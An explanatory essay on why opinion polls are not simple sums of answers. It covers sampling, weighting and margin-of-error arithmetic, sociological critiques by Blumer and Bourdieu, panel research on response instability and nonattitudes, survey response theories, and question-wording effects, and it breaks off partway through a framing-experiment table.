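# Why opinion polls do not simply sum individual answers

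## What does a poll add up?

An opinion poll is a survey that estimates what a whole population thinks from the answers of a small part of it. Pollsters choose a sample of people, ask them all the same questions and publish the answers as percentages. Newspapers, parties and governments use the results to track support for leaders and policies and, before an election, to judge who is ahead. "Scientific" polls arrived in the United States in 1936, and George Gallup and Elmo Roper were among the first to run them (Igo, 2006).

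### From interviews to a percentage

In July 2026, 33% of American adults approved of the way Donald Trump was handling his job as president, and 66% disapproved. These figures are estimates from 1,165 interviews, not a count of all adults in the country. They come from AP-NORC (2026), the polling partnership of the Associated Press and NORC, a research institution at the University of Chicago.

NORC drew the respondents at random from AmeriSpeak, a standing panel that it recruits from randomly selected households. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), 24.9% of the households approached had joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members invited in July completed the survey. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall response rate of 7.4%.

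AP-NORC asked respondents whether they approved or disapproved of "the way Donald Trump is handling his job as president". Half of them saw the answer options in reverse order, so that a habit of picking the first option would not favour one side. Those who skipped the question or said they did not know got a follow-up question about which way they would lean if they had to choose. After the follow-up, only about 1% leaned neither way. AP-NORC also removed 83 interviews from people who had left at least half the questions blank, finished in less than a third of the median time, or given the same answer to every item in every grid.

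The last step was weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. Suppose graduates are 35% of adults but 50% of a sample. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person (35 divided by 50) and everyone else as 1.3 (65 divided by 50). If 30% of the graduates approve of the president and 40% of the others do, the raw result is 35% and the weighted result 36.5%. In general the published share is

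weighted share = (sum of the weights of those who approve) / (sum of all the weights)

The July weights made the sample match the population on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote, but the sample could still differ from the population in other ways.

The total also depends on whom the pollster sets out to count. Morris (2026), in *Poll*, reported 31% approval among all adults shortly after the midterm elections of November 2026. In the same month, Stevenson (2026), in *How Trump’s approval rating has changed since midterms drubbing*, reported 36% from a survey of registered voters by the Economist and the pollster YouGov. Different pollsters also ran the two polls on different dates, so the five-point gap does not show that people changed their minds.

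### The margin of error

AP-NORC attached a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points to its July results. The margin of error is the range that allows for the luck of the draw in a random sample, and for no other source of error. Two random samples from one population differ a little because they contain different people, and probability theory gives the size of the spread. If a share p of the population approves, and a pollster interviews n people at random, then in about 95 samples out of 100 the result will land within this distance of p:

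margin of error = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far results typically differ from the true share, and 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of that share. With 1,000 interviews and an even split, p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, and the square root of that is 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

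A lead has a wider margin than a share. When two candidates divide the whole vote between them, every point that chance adds to one comes off the other, so a tied race can show up as 53 to 47 after an error of only three points. For two candidates with shares a and b, the formula is

margin on the lead = 1.96 × √( (a + b − (a − b)²) / n )

With 1,000 interviews and a 50–50 race, the margin of error on the lead is 6.2 points, exactly twice the margin on each candidate's share. If 10% of respondents are undecided and the rest split evenly, it is 5.9 points. So a candidate reported as four points ahead with a three-point margin of error may not be ahead.

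ABC News, in *Sampling Error*, cautions that a single published number oversimplifies in other ways too. The margin of error is smaller for a lopsided result, at 1.9 points for a 90% to 10% split in 1,000 interviews. Subgroups have larger margins. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, gives a margin of 6.9 points for 200 Hispanic respondents within a sample of 1,000. Extra interviews help less and less because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 interviews reduces the margin by only about a point, and halving it takes four times as many interviews.

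The formula gives a margin of error of 2.9 points for the July poll's 1,165 interviews, but AP-NORC published 3.7. The larger figure includes the design effect, which is the precision lost through weighting and the way the sample was built. Weighting makes some respondents count for more than others, so their individual quirks have more effect on the result. A simple random sample of about 700 people would have given a margin of 3.7 points.

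A change between two polls has its own margin of error. By late September, Trump's approval in the AP-NORC series had fallen from 33% to 31%. The later poll had 2,140 interviews and a margin of 2.9 points, and the earlier poll's margin was 3.7 points. For two separate samples, the margin on the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared margins, here √(3.7² + 2.9²), or about 4.7 points, so chance alone could easily produce a two-point fall.

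This arithmetic assumes a random sample. AAPOR says the margin does not apply to polls whose participants opt in online. Some pollsters publish a "credibility interval" for such polls instead, but it depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, names three sources of error that the margin of error formula leaves out even for a random sample: people the sampling method cannot reach, people who do not respond, and faults in measurement. She quotes the pollster Burns Roper, who called the margin "highly misleading" because most people take it for the total error. She also reports a proposal, based on more than 4,000 state election polls, to double the published margin. That kind of correction is possible for election polls because they can be checked against the vote count. Polls of presidential approval have no such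 check, and AAPOR's position is that nobody can know the precise total error in a poll finding.

### Four conditions for a simple sum

If a pollster could afford to invite every adult in the country, chance would no longer affect who was invited. Even then, the resulting percentage would be a plain sum of the public's opinions only under four conditions.

- People hold an answer before anyone asks. This fails when respondents make one up on the spot, in which case they may well give a different one next month.
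- The question draws that answer out unchanged. It will not if the wording, the answer options or an earlier question nudges people to one side.
- Errors cancel in the total. Slips in opposite directions do offset each other, but a misunderstanding that most respondents share moves the result however many of them there are.
- Those who respond stand for those who do not. They stop doing so when, for instance, people who distrust institutions also refuse surveys, and the survey is about trust.

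A little notation from the textbook chapter *Questionnaire Design* helps to keep these apart. It writes one person's recorded answer on one occasion as

y = μ + ε + u

Here μ is the person's underlying view, ε is the gap between that view and what the question actually measures, and u is the error in the reply on that occasion. Averaging over everyone who responds gives

average y = average μ + average ε + average u

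The first condition is that μ exists. The second makes ε zero, the third makes the average of u zero, and the fourth makes the average μ of the respondents equal to that of the whole population. Random errors in u average out towards zero as the number of interviews grows, but a leading question that pushes everyone three points the same way still shifts the average by three points in a sample of a million.

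Pollsters can't check answers against the opinions behind them, because nobody can observe μ, but they can compare two versions of a question. In a split-ballot experiment, they randomly assign respondents to groups that get different versions of a question or different question orders. Random assignment means the groups should hold the same opinions, give or take sampling error, so any larger gap between their results must come from the change in the questionnaire.

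Splitting a sample makes the results less precise. Washington Post-ABC News-Ipsos (2026) interviewed 2,560 adults in April and asked only half of them some of the questions. The margin of error was 2 points for the full sample and 2.8 for each half. If the two halves had answered different versions of one question, their results would have had to differ by about 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing versions this way can show that a change of wording affected the answers, but not which version came closer to what people think, or whether they had a settled opinion.

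### Is public opinion a sum at all?

The four conditions assume that public opinion can be found by adding up individual answers. Some sociologists have never accepted that. Charles Horton Cooley, writing before modern polls existed, argued in *The Theory of Public Opinion* that public opinion is "no mere aggregate of separate individual judgments" but a product of communication, and that an average gives no idea of it. The psychologist Floyd Allport took the opposite view in *Toward a Science of Public Opinion* (1937), where he dismissed the public's "voice" as a fiction and saw only groupings of particular people.

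The sociologist Herbert Blumer made the fullest attack on polls in an address to the American Sociological Society in December 1947. He published the paper the next year and reprinted it in *Symbolic Interactionism* (Blumer, 1969). He set aside whether individual answers are accurate, so his argument would stand even if all four conditions held.

Herbert Blumer argued in "Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling" (1948) that much of collective life consists of what organised groups do, including companies, trade associations, unions, ethnic groups and farmers' organisations. These groups differ in power and prestige. They press their views on legislators, officials and executives through letters, lobbies, delegations and meetings, and these decision-makers weigh each view by the backing they think it has. Blumer concluded that the public opinion that affects anything is the pattern of views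 that reaches decision-makers, which is formed and conveyed by groups of unequal influence.

A sample leaves out that structure and treats society, in Blumer's words, as "only an aggregation of disparate individuals". Pollsters record a respondent's age, sex and education, but these seldom show whether the person has a following, speaks for an organisation or intends to act on the opinion. Someone reading the poll cannot tell whether an answer came from an archbishop or an itinerant labourer. A senator who sees 60% support for a bill does not know whether those supporters will organise or soon forget the matter.

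Blumer conceded that sampling suits elections, because people vote separately and each vote counts equally. He accepted it for studying toothpaste sales and cinema attendance too. But he denied that success in forecasting elections proved anything about using polls where people do not act as equals.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in a 1972 lecture. In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, Bourdieu (1973) rejected three assumptions that he argued polls rest on: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

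He challenged the first by pointing to the people who do not reply. In the French surveys he examined, women left questions unanswered more often than men, and the gap widened as the questions became more political. The gap between more and less educated people widened as questions called for more knowledge. He noted that French newspapers had begun to print the share with no opinion, but anyone who handles the figures can still recalculate the percentages without that group. In his example, 20% favour a government, 50% oppose it and 30% do not answer. Leaving out those who do not answer raises opposition to 71%.

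The choice of which answers to count still affects the result. After the 2026 midterms, *In Wake of Democrats’ Midterm Victory, Majority of Americans Approve* (Shepard, Daniller and Van Green, 2026) reported on a Pew Research Center survey that asked about possible congressional investigations of the Trump administration. In the survey, 32% said investigating was the right thing to do, 19% said it was the wrong thing, 23% said it was too early to tell, and 25% had not heard of any such plans. Support was therefore 32% among all respondents and 63% among those who took a side, and both figures are correct. AP-NORC's follow-up question on approval instead turns some non-answers into leanings before the answers are added up.

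Bourdieu's argument about equal value was close to Blumer's. A minister of education, he said, responds to telephone calls and visits from the heads of institutions, which carry "mobilised opinion", the opinion of people organised around an interest. On the third assumption, he counted the poll questions asked about education. French polling institutes had asked more than 200 since the upheavals of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. The number rose because education had become a problem for the government, not because parents had become ten times as interested in schools. Allport, who was not a critic of counting opinions, had already objected in *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion* (1940) that poll questions rested on the clichés newspaper editors attributed to the man in the street.

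Bourdieu did not want to abolish polls, and he granted that they forecast elections well in stable times. But he thought they failed in a crisis, when people have to choose between groups and those who had given no answer suddenly take a position.

Pollsters reply that elections also count everyone equally. Igo shows that Gallup and Roper presented their work as a democratic craft, and Gallup wanted to know what "the common man" was thinking. On this view, an election is the right model of public opinion, and a poll extends it to issues on which nobody gets to vote. A poll also gives a voice to people whom legislators might otherwise never hear because they have no union, lobby or association to speak for them.

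Blumer knew this argument and called it a "normative plea", a claim about what public opinion ought to be, whereas he was describing how it works. The distinction is fair, and some evidence supports him. The Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, cites a study by the political scientist Susan Herbst in which state officials tended to discount polls and paid more attention to media reports and interest groups. But that finding also supports the pollsters. If officials mostly hear from organised groups, a poll that counts each answer equally gives them information that their usual sources leave out.

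Much of the dispute is over what "public opinion" should refer to. Working out whether a bill will pass requires Blumer's analysis of groups and pressures, while learning how many citizens favour it requires counting them as equals. The count measures collective opinion in the sense of the distribution of answers across the public. Even Blumer allowed that a "referendum" of this kind might serve as a "corrective supplement" to organised opinion, though never as a substitute for it. Bourdieu's objections are harder for pollsters to set aside, because two of them apply to the count itself. Some of the people counted may have had no opinion, and the poll's sponsors chose the question.

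## Do people hold the opinions that polls ask about?

An ordinary poll cannot show whether people had an answer before the interviewer asked, because each person answers only once. A panel study partly tests this by interviewing the same people again months or years later. Someone with a settled opinion should give the same answer again unless they have changed their mind. When a person answers the same question differently at different times, researchers call it response instability. Panel studies have found a great deal of it, and political scientists have argued about the cause since the 1960s.

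### Converse's panel

The Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan interviewed the same sample of Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Interviewers read out statements about policy, for instance that the government should leave electric power and housing to private businessmen. For each statement, they asked whether the person had an opinion before asking whether they agreed. The 1956 introduction also made it easy to decline by telling people that nobody expected them to have an opinion on everything, according to *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981), a review of this research.

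Many people who took a side on a question in one interview switched sides in the next. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, found that on a typical item only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

People might simply have been changing their minds, but then the changes should have built up over time. Suppose everyone has a 65% chance of keeping to their side over two years and a 35% chance of switching. After four years, the people on their original side are those who stayed put twice and those who switched and then switched back:

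0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545

Agreement with the first answer would drop from 65% to about 55%. Converse found no such drop. He measured stability with correlations, which are 1 when the first set of answers predicts the second perfectly and 0 when it doesn't help predict the second at all. Answers given four years apart, in 1956 and 1960, were correlated about as strongly as answers given two years apart, in 1958 and 1960.

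Converse showed that no single process of change, shared by everyone, could produce this pattern. He proposed instead that the public divides into two groups on any issue. A core holds a firm opinion and never moves, while everyone else answers at random. If the core is a share h of the public, the share who take the same side twice is the whole core plus half of the rest:

0.65 = h + (1 − h)/2

This gives h = 0.30, so on a typical item about 30% of people would have a real opinion and 70% would be answering as if they had tossed a coin. The model also explains why the extra two years made no difference. People with real opinions give the same answer each time, and the random answers given in 1960 are unrelated to those given in either 1958 or 1956.

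The second group's answers are called nonattitudes, which are survey answers from people who have no opinion on the matter.

Converse tested the model with the third interview. If 30 people out of 100 are in the core, the other 70 are guessing, and half of them will switch sides between the first two interviews by chance. The 35 people who switched are therefore all guessers, and the 65 who did not are the 30 core members and 35 guessers who happened to give the same answer twice. In the third interview, the switchers should split evenly whatever they said in the second, while the others should repeat their earlier answer fairly often.

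He first tried this on the statement about private business. The subject was remote from most people's lives, and nothing had happened in those years to change the minds of people who cared about it. The model predicted a correlation between the second and third interviews of 0.00 among the switchers and 0.47 among the rest. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49.

No other item fitted so well, and Converse attributed the discrepancies to a small third group who had really changed their minds. He concluded that "large portions of an electorate do not have meaningful beliefs" even on questions that politicians had fought over for years. He thought each issue had its own "issue public" of people who cared about it. None of the eight he examined included a clear majority of the electorate, and the one for private business included less than 20%. Membership also varied a good deal between issues,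 so a person who followed racial policy closely might have no view on foreign aid, or vice versa.

Opinions were steadier on issues that affected jobs or a visible social group. Party loyalty was far steadier than any policy opinion. Converse found this ironic, since parties are supposed to be a means to policies.

### Achen's rival explanation

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), the political scientist Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews and concluded that nearly all the inconsistency came from vague wording and answer categories rather than from the respondents. Someone who wants the government to build housing but leave electricity alone has a clear opinion, yet no obvious way to answer a question about both. They may agree one year and disagree two years later without having changed their mind.

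In the notation introduced earlier, each person has an underlying view μ that stays put, and each interview adds a fresh error u. If the errors are independent of one another and of the view, the correlation between two interviews is

correlation = variance of μ / (variance of μ + variance of u)

Variance measures how much something differs from one person to the next or, for u, from one answer to the next. Time does not appear in the formula. If underlying views account for 30% of the variation in answers, the correlation will be 0.3 after two, four or ten years, which is the pattern Converse found.

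A third interview makes it possible to separate noise from real change. If views drift, the correlation over four years has to be lower than the correlation over two. In a simplified version of the calculation, the reliability of the question (the share of the variation that comes from real differences in opinion) is

reliability = (correlation 1956–58 × correlation 1958–60) / correlation 1956–60

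If all three correlations are 0.3, the reliability is 0.3. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability gives the stability of the underlying opinions, which here is 0.3/0.3, or 1. This means that the opinions have not changed, although the answers are very noisy.

The correlations would be the same if 30% of people answered with perfect reliability and the rest guessed, or if everyone had a stable opinion and answered with 30% reliability, so they don't show which is true.

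Converse estimated that about nine in ten members of Congress would have given the same answers if asked again, which would suggest that the issues were clear enough to people who followed them. But he had not interviewed politicians repeatedly, so he inferred the figure from how well their answers matched their votes. Achen and Smith both point out that members of Congress also answered questions worded differently from those the public answered.

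A better argument for Converse is that people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard question on it, though the wording was the same for everyone. Their answers were almost as stable as party loyalty. But Achen estimated how noisy each respondent's answers were and found only slight differences between kinds of people. If ignorance were the cause, the less informed should have been much noisier. A few years later, Robert Erikson reanalyzed the data and rejected the literal version of Converse's two-group model, though its near-perfect fit on private business remains hard to attribute to luck.

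### Later evidence

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder gave Achen's side new support in 2008. They averaged each person's answers to several questions on the same broad subject. If each answer reflects a stable opinion plus some noise, averaging should cancel part of the noise. The averages were much more stable than single answers, and they concluded that most people have stable views on broad areas of policy.

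In *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) found the same result in several American and British panels but disputed what it meant. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, the correlation between the two interviews rose from 0.43 for a single economic question to 0.61 for an average of four. But averaging reduces random variation whether it comes from people's opinions wavering or from people misunderstanding a question.

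Freeder and colleagues proposed a different test. Respondents in these panels had also said where the parties or presidential candidates stood on the same issues. The researchers counted someone as knowing the positions on an issue if that person put the left-wing side to the left of the right-wing side in both interviews. If vague questions were the main problem, the answers of people who knew the positions should have been unstable too.

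People who knew where the candidates stood on economic issues held more stable views on those issues. In the 1972–76 panel, people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues had a correlation of 0.88 between their own views in the two interviews. For people who placed them correctly on none, it was 0.36, even with the four answers averaged. Across the panels with four economic questions, the figures were 0.82 and 0.34. General political knowledge, which earlier researchers had used for this test, made much less difference. In the 1972–76 panel, the correlation was 0.57 for the least informed fifth and 0.67 for the best informed.

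People who know the parties' positions might give more stable answers just because they are older, more attentive or more careful with surveys. To rule this out, Freeder and colleagues compared each person's answers on different issues. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue when they knew where the parties stood on it. The researchers conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Abortion and school busing were partial exceptions, because even people who did not know where the parties stood gave moderately stable answers on them.

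This is good evidence that vague wording is not the main cause, but weaker evidence that the stable minority worked out their opinions for themselves, because people who follow a party's line can also give stable answers. Freeder and colleagues take no position on whether people learn what the parties think because they care about an issue, or adopt their party's line once they hear it. They allow that some respondents may only be repeating that line because it is the first thing that comes to mind.

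Researchers have also tested for nonattitudes by asking people about obscure or fictitious laws. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two obscure bills, and between 26% and 31% gave an opinion. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a law they had made up, 33% took a side. These respondents had no opinion of the law to report, so the results show that polls can record nonattitudes as opinions.

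The answers still followed a pattern. One of the obscure bills, the Monetary Control Bill, dealt with bank regulation. People who were most worried about inflation tended to favour it, apparently because its name made them think it was a measure against inflation. Smith points out that such people are applying a real attitude to a mistaken idea of the question. They could even give the same answer two years later, and so appear in a panel study to have a stable opinion.

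A "don't know" answer is no clearer a sign of whether someone holds an opinion. In the 1956 Michigan survey, about 61% of those who did not take a side said they had no opinion, while 34% said they were not sure or that it depended. People in the second category had thought of points on both sides, so they do not clearly fit either of Converse's two groups, one with a fixed opinion and the other with none.

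### Answering with whatever comes to mind

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman built a theory around people like this. They began with a 1980 panel in which the American National Election Studies asked the same people the same questions in January and June. One question was whether the United States should try very hard to get along with Russia or whether that would be a big mistake. The table, taken from the paper, gives each combination of January and June answers as a percentage of all respondents.

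| Answer in January | June: cooperate | June: middle | June: tougher | June: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 25 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Middle | 8 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Tougher | 8 | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| Unsure | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Half the sample gave the same answer both times (the diagonal from top left to bottom right), and another 13% switched from one side to the other. A question on government services gave almost the same result. Zaller and Feldman put the usual rate of identical answers at 45% to 55%, compared with about 30% by chance alone.

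Zaller and Feldman thought neither Converse's explanation nor Achen's was good enough. Converse's boldest claim was about very abstract issues and did not apply well to ordinary ones. Achen's "measurement error" often made up half or more of the variation in answers, and nobody could say what it consisted of. Zaller and Feldman considered the term little more than another name for what researchers had failed to explain.

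Their own theory starts from "considerations", the reasons that come to mind for favouring one side of an issue. If a question about defence spending makes someone think of Pentagon waste, that thought is a consideration against the spending. The theory has three axioms.

- **Ambivalence.** Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
- **Response.** People answer by averaging the considerations that are prominent in their minds at that moment.
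- **Accessibility.** Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, but those a person has thought about recently are more likely to.

On this view, people answering a poll usually form a preference on the spot instead of reporting one they already held, a process called preference construction. They base it on considerations they already have in mind. If 80% of a woman's considerations on an issue are liberal and she answers with the first that comes to mind, she will give the liberal answer 80% of the time. The chance that two of her answers match is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, which is not far from Converse's 13 in 20 (65%). If she instead draws three considerations at random and goes with the majority, the chance of a liberal answer rises to about 90% and the chance of a match to 81%. If the theory is right, people who think about politics more, and have more considerations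 to draw on, should therefore give steadier answers, and later panel studies found that they do.

The theory also fits the pattern in Converse's panel. If respondents' mixes of considerations stay the same, their answers should correlate as strongly across four years as across two. The correlations are consistent with all three theories, so they can't be used to choose among them.

#### Asking people what they were thinking

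To observe the considerations themselves, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 pilot study that interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. It asked about guaranteed jobs, aid to black Americans, and government services. A randomly chosen half of the respondents answered each question and then told the interviewer what had gone through their minds. The other half heard each question and talked about what its main phrases brought to mind before answering. Coders marked each remark as liberal, conservative or neither.

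Most people had reasons on both sides. About 75% of those who talked before answering showed some conflict or ambivalence on each issue over the two interviews, compared with between 36% and 48% of those who explained their answers afterwards.

People's remarks also correlated with their answers in a single interview, averaging about 0.70 for those who explained themselves after answering and 0.40 for those who made their remarks before answering. The higher figure is less convincing, because people who have just taken a side may well make up reasons to defend it. The 0.40 does not have this problem, and coders found those remarks harder to classify, which would lower the correlation. It could easily have been zero, since psychologists had found cases in which people's judgments were unrelated to the thoughts they could list, apparently because they were recalling judgments they had made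 long before.

The answers of one respondent, a teacher, illustrate this instability. In May the teacher wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The question had brought a different subject to mind each time, so the change did not come from confusion about one fixed opinion. It would also be odd to call either answer a nonattitude, since the teacher felt strongly both times.

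To test this more widely, Zaller and Feldman scored how far each person's remarks leaned one way:

consistency = |liberal remarks − conservative remarks| / (liberal + conservative + ambivalent remarks)

A score of 1 means that all of a person's remarks were on the same side, and 0 means that they were evenly split. People with mixed remarks should repeat their answer about half the time, and people with one-sided remarks should nearly always repeat it. Among those who made their remarks after answering, 50% of people with a score of 0 gave the same answer on guaranteed jobs in both months, compared with 91% of those with a score of 1. On aid to black Americans, the figures were 57% and 96%. The groups with a score of 0 had only 7 to 11 people, but the trend was in the predicted direction on all three issues. It was weaker among people who made their remarks before answering.

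The score predicted stability when it included remarks from both interviews, but hardly at all when it included remarks from only one. The conflict seems to be mostly between one interview and the next, so people may feel quite sure of an answer today and equally sure of the opposite next month. Pollsters would not detect this conflict by asking people how certain they are.

#### What the theory adds, and where it falls short

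Converse and Achen tried to explain why answers vary at random. Neither theory gives much reason to expect large groups of people to shift in the same direction when a pollster changes something that ought not to matter. Zaller and Feldman's theory does, because it holds that people give more weight to a consideration when something brings it to mind. This accounts for the effects of question wording and order. In one Cold War experiment, for example, an earlier question changed how many Americans said they would let communist reporters into the country. The theory also covers influences outside the questionnaire. People give a problem more weight in judging the president when television news has been running stories on it, and Roman Catholics gave answers closer to church teaching on subjects such as birth control when something had just reminded them of their religion.

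Adding a name to a question can also change the answers. During the Vietnam War, support for a policy rose when the question mentioned that President Johnson favoured it, and support for the war rose when the question mentioned communism. John Mueller, who studied these polls, noticed that Americans were strongly anti-communist and yet needed reminding of it. People whose answers depended on that reminder had a reaction to communism but no fixed opinion of the war.

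Making people think before answering did not make their answers steadier, although the idea that people answer from too few considerations predicts that it should. Among the least politically aware, the correlation between May and June answers on guaranteed jobs was 0.68 for those who answered straight away and 0.45 for those who had to stop and think. The comparison was unfair because only the first group had an explicit way to say they had no interest in the issue. Among the least aware, 38% of the first group gave no opinion, against 4% of the second, so those in the first group who did give one probably had firmer views. But the psychologist Timothy Wilson had found in separate experiments that asking people for their reasons makes their stated attitudes less reliable. Zaller and Feldman suggest that people list the reasons that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings.

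The theory is about opinions on policies, and there is evidence that people judge politicians differently: they keep an overall judgment in memory and update it as they hear more. If so, a question about presidential approval may draw on an existing judgment, while one about a trade bill requires most people to form one. Party loyalty was the most stable answer in Converse's panel, which is consistent with this.

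Whether unstable answers come from conflicting thoughts or from no thoughts at all probably depends on the issue. Converse considered whether the people in his random group were evenly torn, and rejected the idea as absurd for the question on private business. It would mean that some people had firm answers and everyone else was split exactly 50–50, with nobody leaning 60–40 or 80–20. For the other questions, he admitted that a continuous range of leanings would fit the data. Those questions were more like the ones pollsters usually ask, so Zaller and Feldman's account fits most polls better.

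### Four steps to an answer

Psychologists had been studying the same problem in more detail. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divided answering a question into four steps.

1. Interpret the question and decide what it is about.
2. Retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings from memory.
3. Combine them into a judgment.
4. Report the judgment by choosing one of the answers on offer, and perhaps edit it first.

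Zaller and Feldman's axioms deal mainly with the second and third steps. A person who believes that abortion is murder can answer a question about abortion with little deliberation, because they already have an answer to retrieve. Someone who has to weigh several beliefs can give different answers on different days, even if none of those beliefs has changed.

How people interpret a question can affect their answer. The teacher who saw schools in May and big government in June was in effect answering two different questions. Tourangeau and Rasinski produced a similar effect on purpose with the Monetary Control Bill. Support for the bill was 12.5% when the preceding questions were neutral and 27.5% when a block of questions about inflation came immediately before it. Fewer people said they did not know after the inflation questions. In a repeat of the experiment with a different unfamiliar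 issue, the effect disappeared when the wording explained the issue. So Achen was right that vague questions can produce unstable answers, at least when people know little about the subject.

Doing all four steps properly takes effort that respondents have little reason to make. Many instead settle for an answer that is good enough, and the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the term "satisficing" to this behavior. They may take the first reasonable option, agree with whatever statement they hear, give every item in a grid the same rating, or say "don't know" to get to the next question. Krosnick expected more satisficing when a question is hard, when the respondent finds such thinking difficult, and when motivation is low. AP-NORC's removal of interviews with rushed or identical answers deals with the crudest cases, but it can't catch a respondent who picks the first plausible answer at a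 normal speed.

Satisficing complicates the argument over nonattitudes, because a person who answers without thought may still have an opinion that they did not bother to recall.

### People who report a different opinion

At the fourth step, people who know what they think may also tell the interviewer something else. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Researchers can measure it directly when they can check answers against records. Smith cites studies in which people overstated how often they voted and whether they had a library card, and understated bankruptcies and drunken driving. No such records exist for opinions, but the same motive could lead people to hide an unpopular one. Some would give the popular answer instead, while others would say "don't know" as a compromise, so a rise in "don't knows" may reflect concealment as well as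 ignorance.

It is often hard to tell whether respondents are hiding their opinions or whether different considerations have come to mind. In 1986 a *New York Times* poll put President Reagan's approval among black Americans at 37%, and shortly afterwards a *Washington Post* poll put it at 23%. The *Post* had used black interviewers, who told respondents that the study was about the attitudes of black Americans. Some respondents may have hidden their approval from a black interviewer, or hidden their disapproval from the *Times*. Zaller and Feldman prefer an explanation in which neither figure is more honest than the other. They suggest that the *Post*'s introduction led people to think of themselves as black Americans when judging Reagan, which brought different considerations to mind.

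#### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without any of them having to tell the interviewer that they do. The researcher randomly splits the sample in half. One half sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other half sees the same list with the sensitive statement added. If the average count is 2.1 in the first half and 2.4 in the second, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 20% agree when asked directly, the ten-point gap is an estimate of the share of people who hide their view.

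The method protects people well enough unless they agree with everything on the list or with nothing on it, since either count would reveal all their answers. It also assumes that the extra statement does not change how people respond to the others.

The main drawback of a list experiment is imprecision. If individual counts have a standard deviation of 1, which is realistic for such a list, and each half of the sample has 500 people, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063. The margin of error is then 12 points, four times that of a direct question put to all 1,000. In the example, the researcher could not rule out that nobody was hiding anything. List experiments also cannot help with nonattitudes, because people can count a statement they have never thought about as easily as one they believe.

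#### Answers as actions

Some people make a point by giving an answer they do not believe. A supporter of the president's party may back the president by saying that the economy is doing well, and an opponent may say the reverse. Researchers call this expressive responding or partisan cheering. They can look for it by asking questions with a known answer and paying some respondents for getting them right. If the gap between the answers of the parties' supporters is smaller among those who are paid, some of it was cheering. Pollsters cannot do this for opinions, because opinions have no correct answer.

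*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) argues that every survey answer is a speech act, a term from the philosophy of language for something a person does by saying something. The theory goes back to J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use words to promise, greet and offend as well as to describe. On this view, an interview is a conversation in which the researcher chooses the questions and possible answers and interprets the responses, but respondents can still decide what to use their answers for. They may report a belief, show loyalty to a group, or troll a pollster they think is biased.

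The paper describes a man so keen to vote that he crashes his car on the way to the polls. If he later tells a survey that he voted, his answer is false, but it may be more accurate than "no" if the researcher was using the question to find out who takes part in civic life. He may even have guessed this. Another respondent might believe that politicians should accept election results but tell a pollster otherwise, out of solidarity with a candidate who has refused to. The published result would then help make that refusal look normal.

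The criticism applies to Zaller and Feldman as much as to Converse and Achen, since all of them treat answers as the output of a process that researchers start. But *How We Do Things with Surveys* accepts that reporting what one thinks is almost certainly the most important thing that respondents do. Its examples show that respondents can also have other motives, which will be more common on some questions than on others. These motives are more likely to be a problem for a question about a party's leader than for one about bank regulation, where few people have a side to support. They are therefore more likely to affect the questions on which people are most likely to have an opinion already.

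## How far does the wording of a question change the result?

If people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, changing the wording of a question may change their answers. Split-ballot experiments since the 1940s have found gaps between wordings ranging from zero to more than 40 percentage points.

When two wordings of a question produce different results, the meaning of the difference depends on how the wordings are related. Some pairs are logically equivalent. If 200 people out of 600 survive, then 400 die, and anyone who changes their answer because a pollster mentions one number instead of the other is being inconsistent. Other pairs emphasize different reasons or ask about slightly different things. A person who wants more "assistance to the poor" and less "welfare" may have a consistent opinion. Researchers call both cases "framing effects", which makes it easy to mistake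 evidence about one for evidence about the other.

### Equivalent wordings

In the best-known example, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students in Stanford and British Columbia classrooms to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes to combat it. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

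| Version | Sure option | Gamble | Chose sure option | Chose gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people live | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

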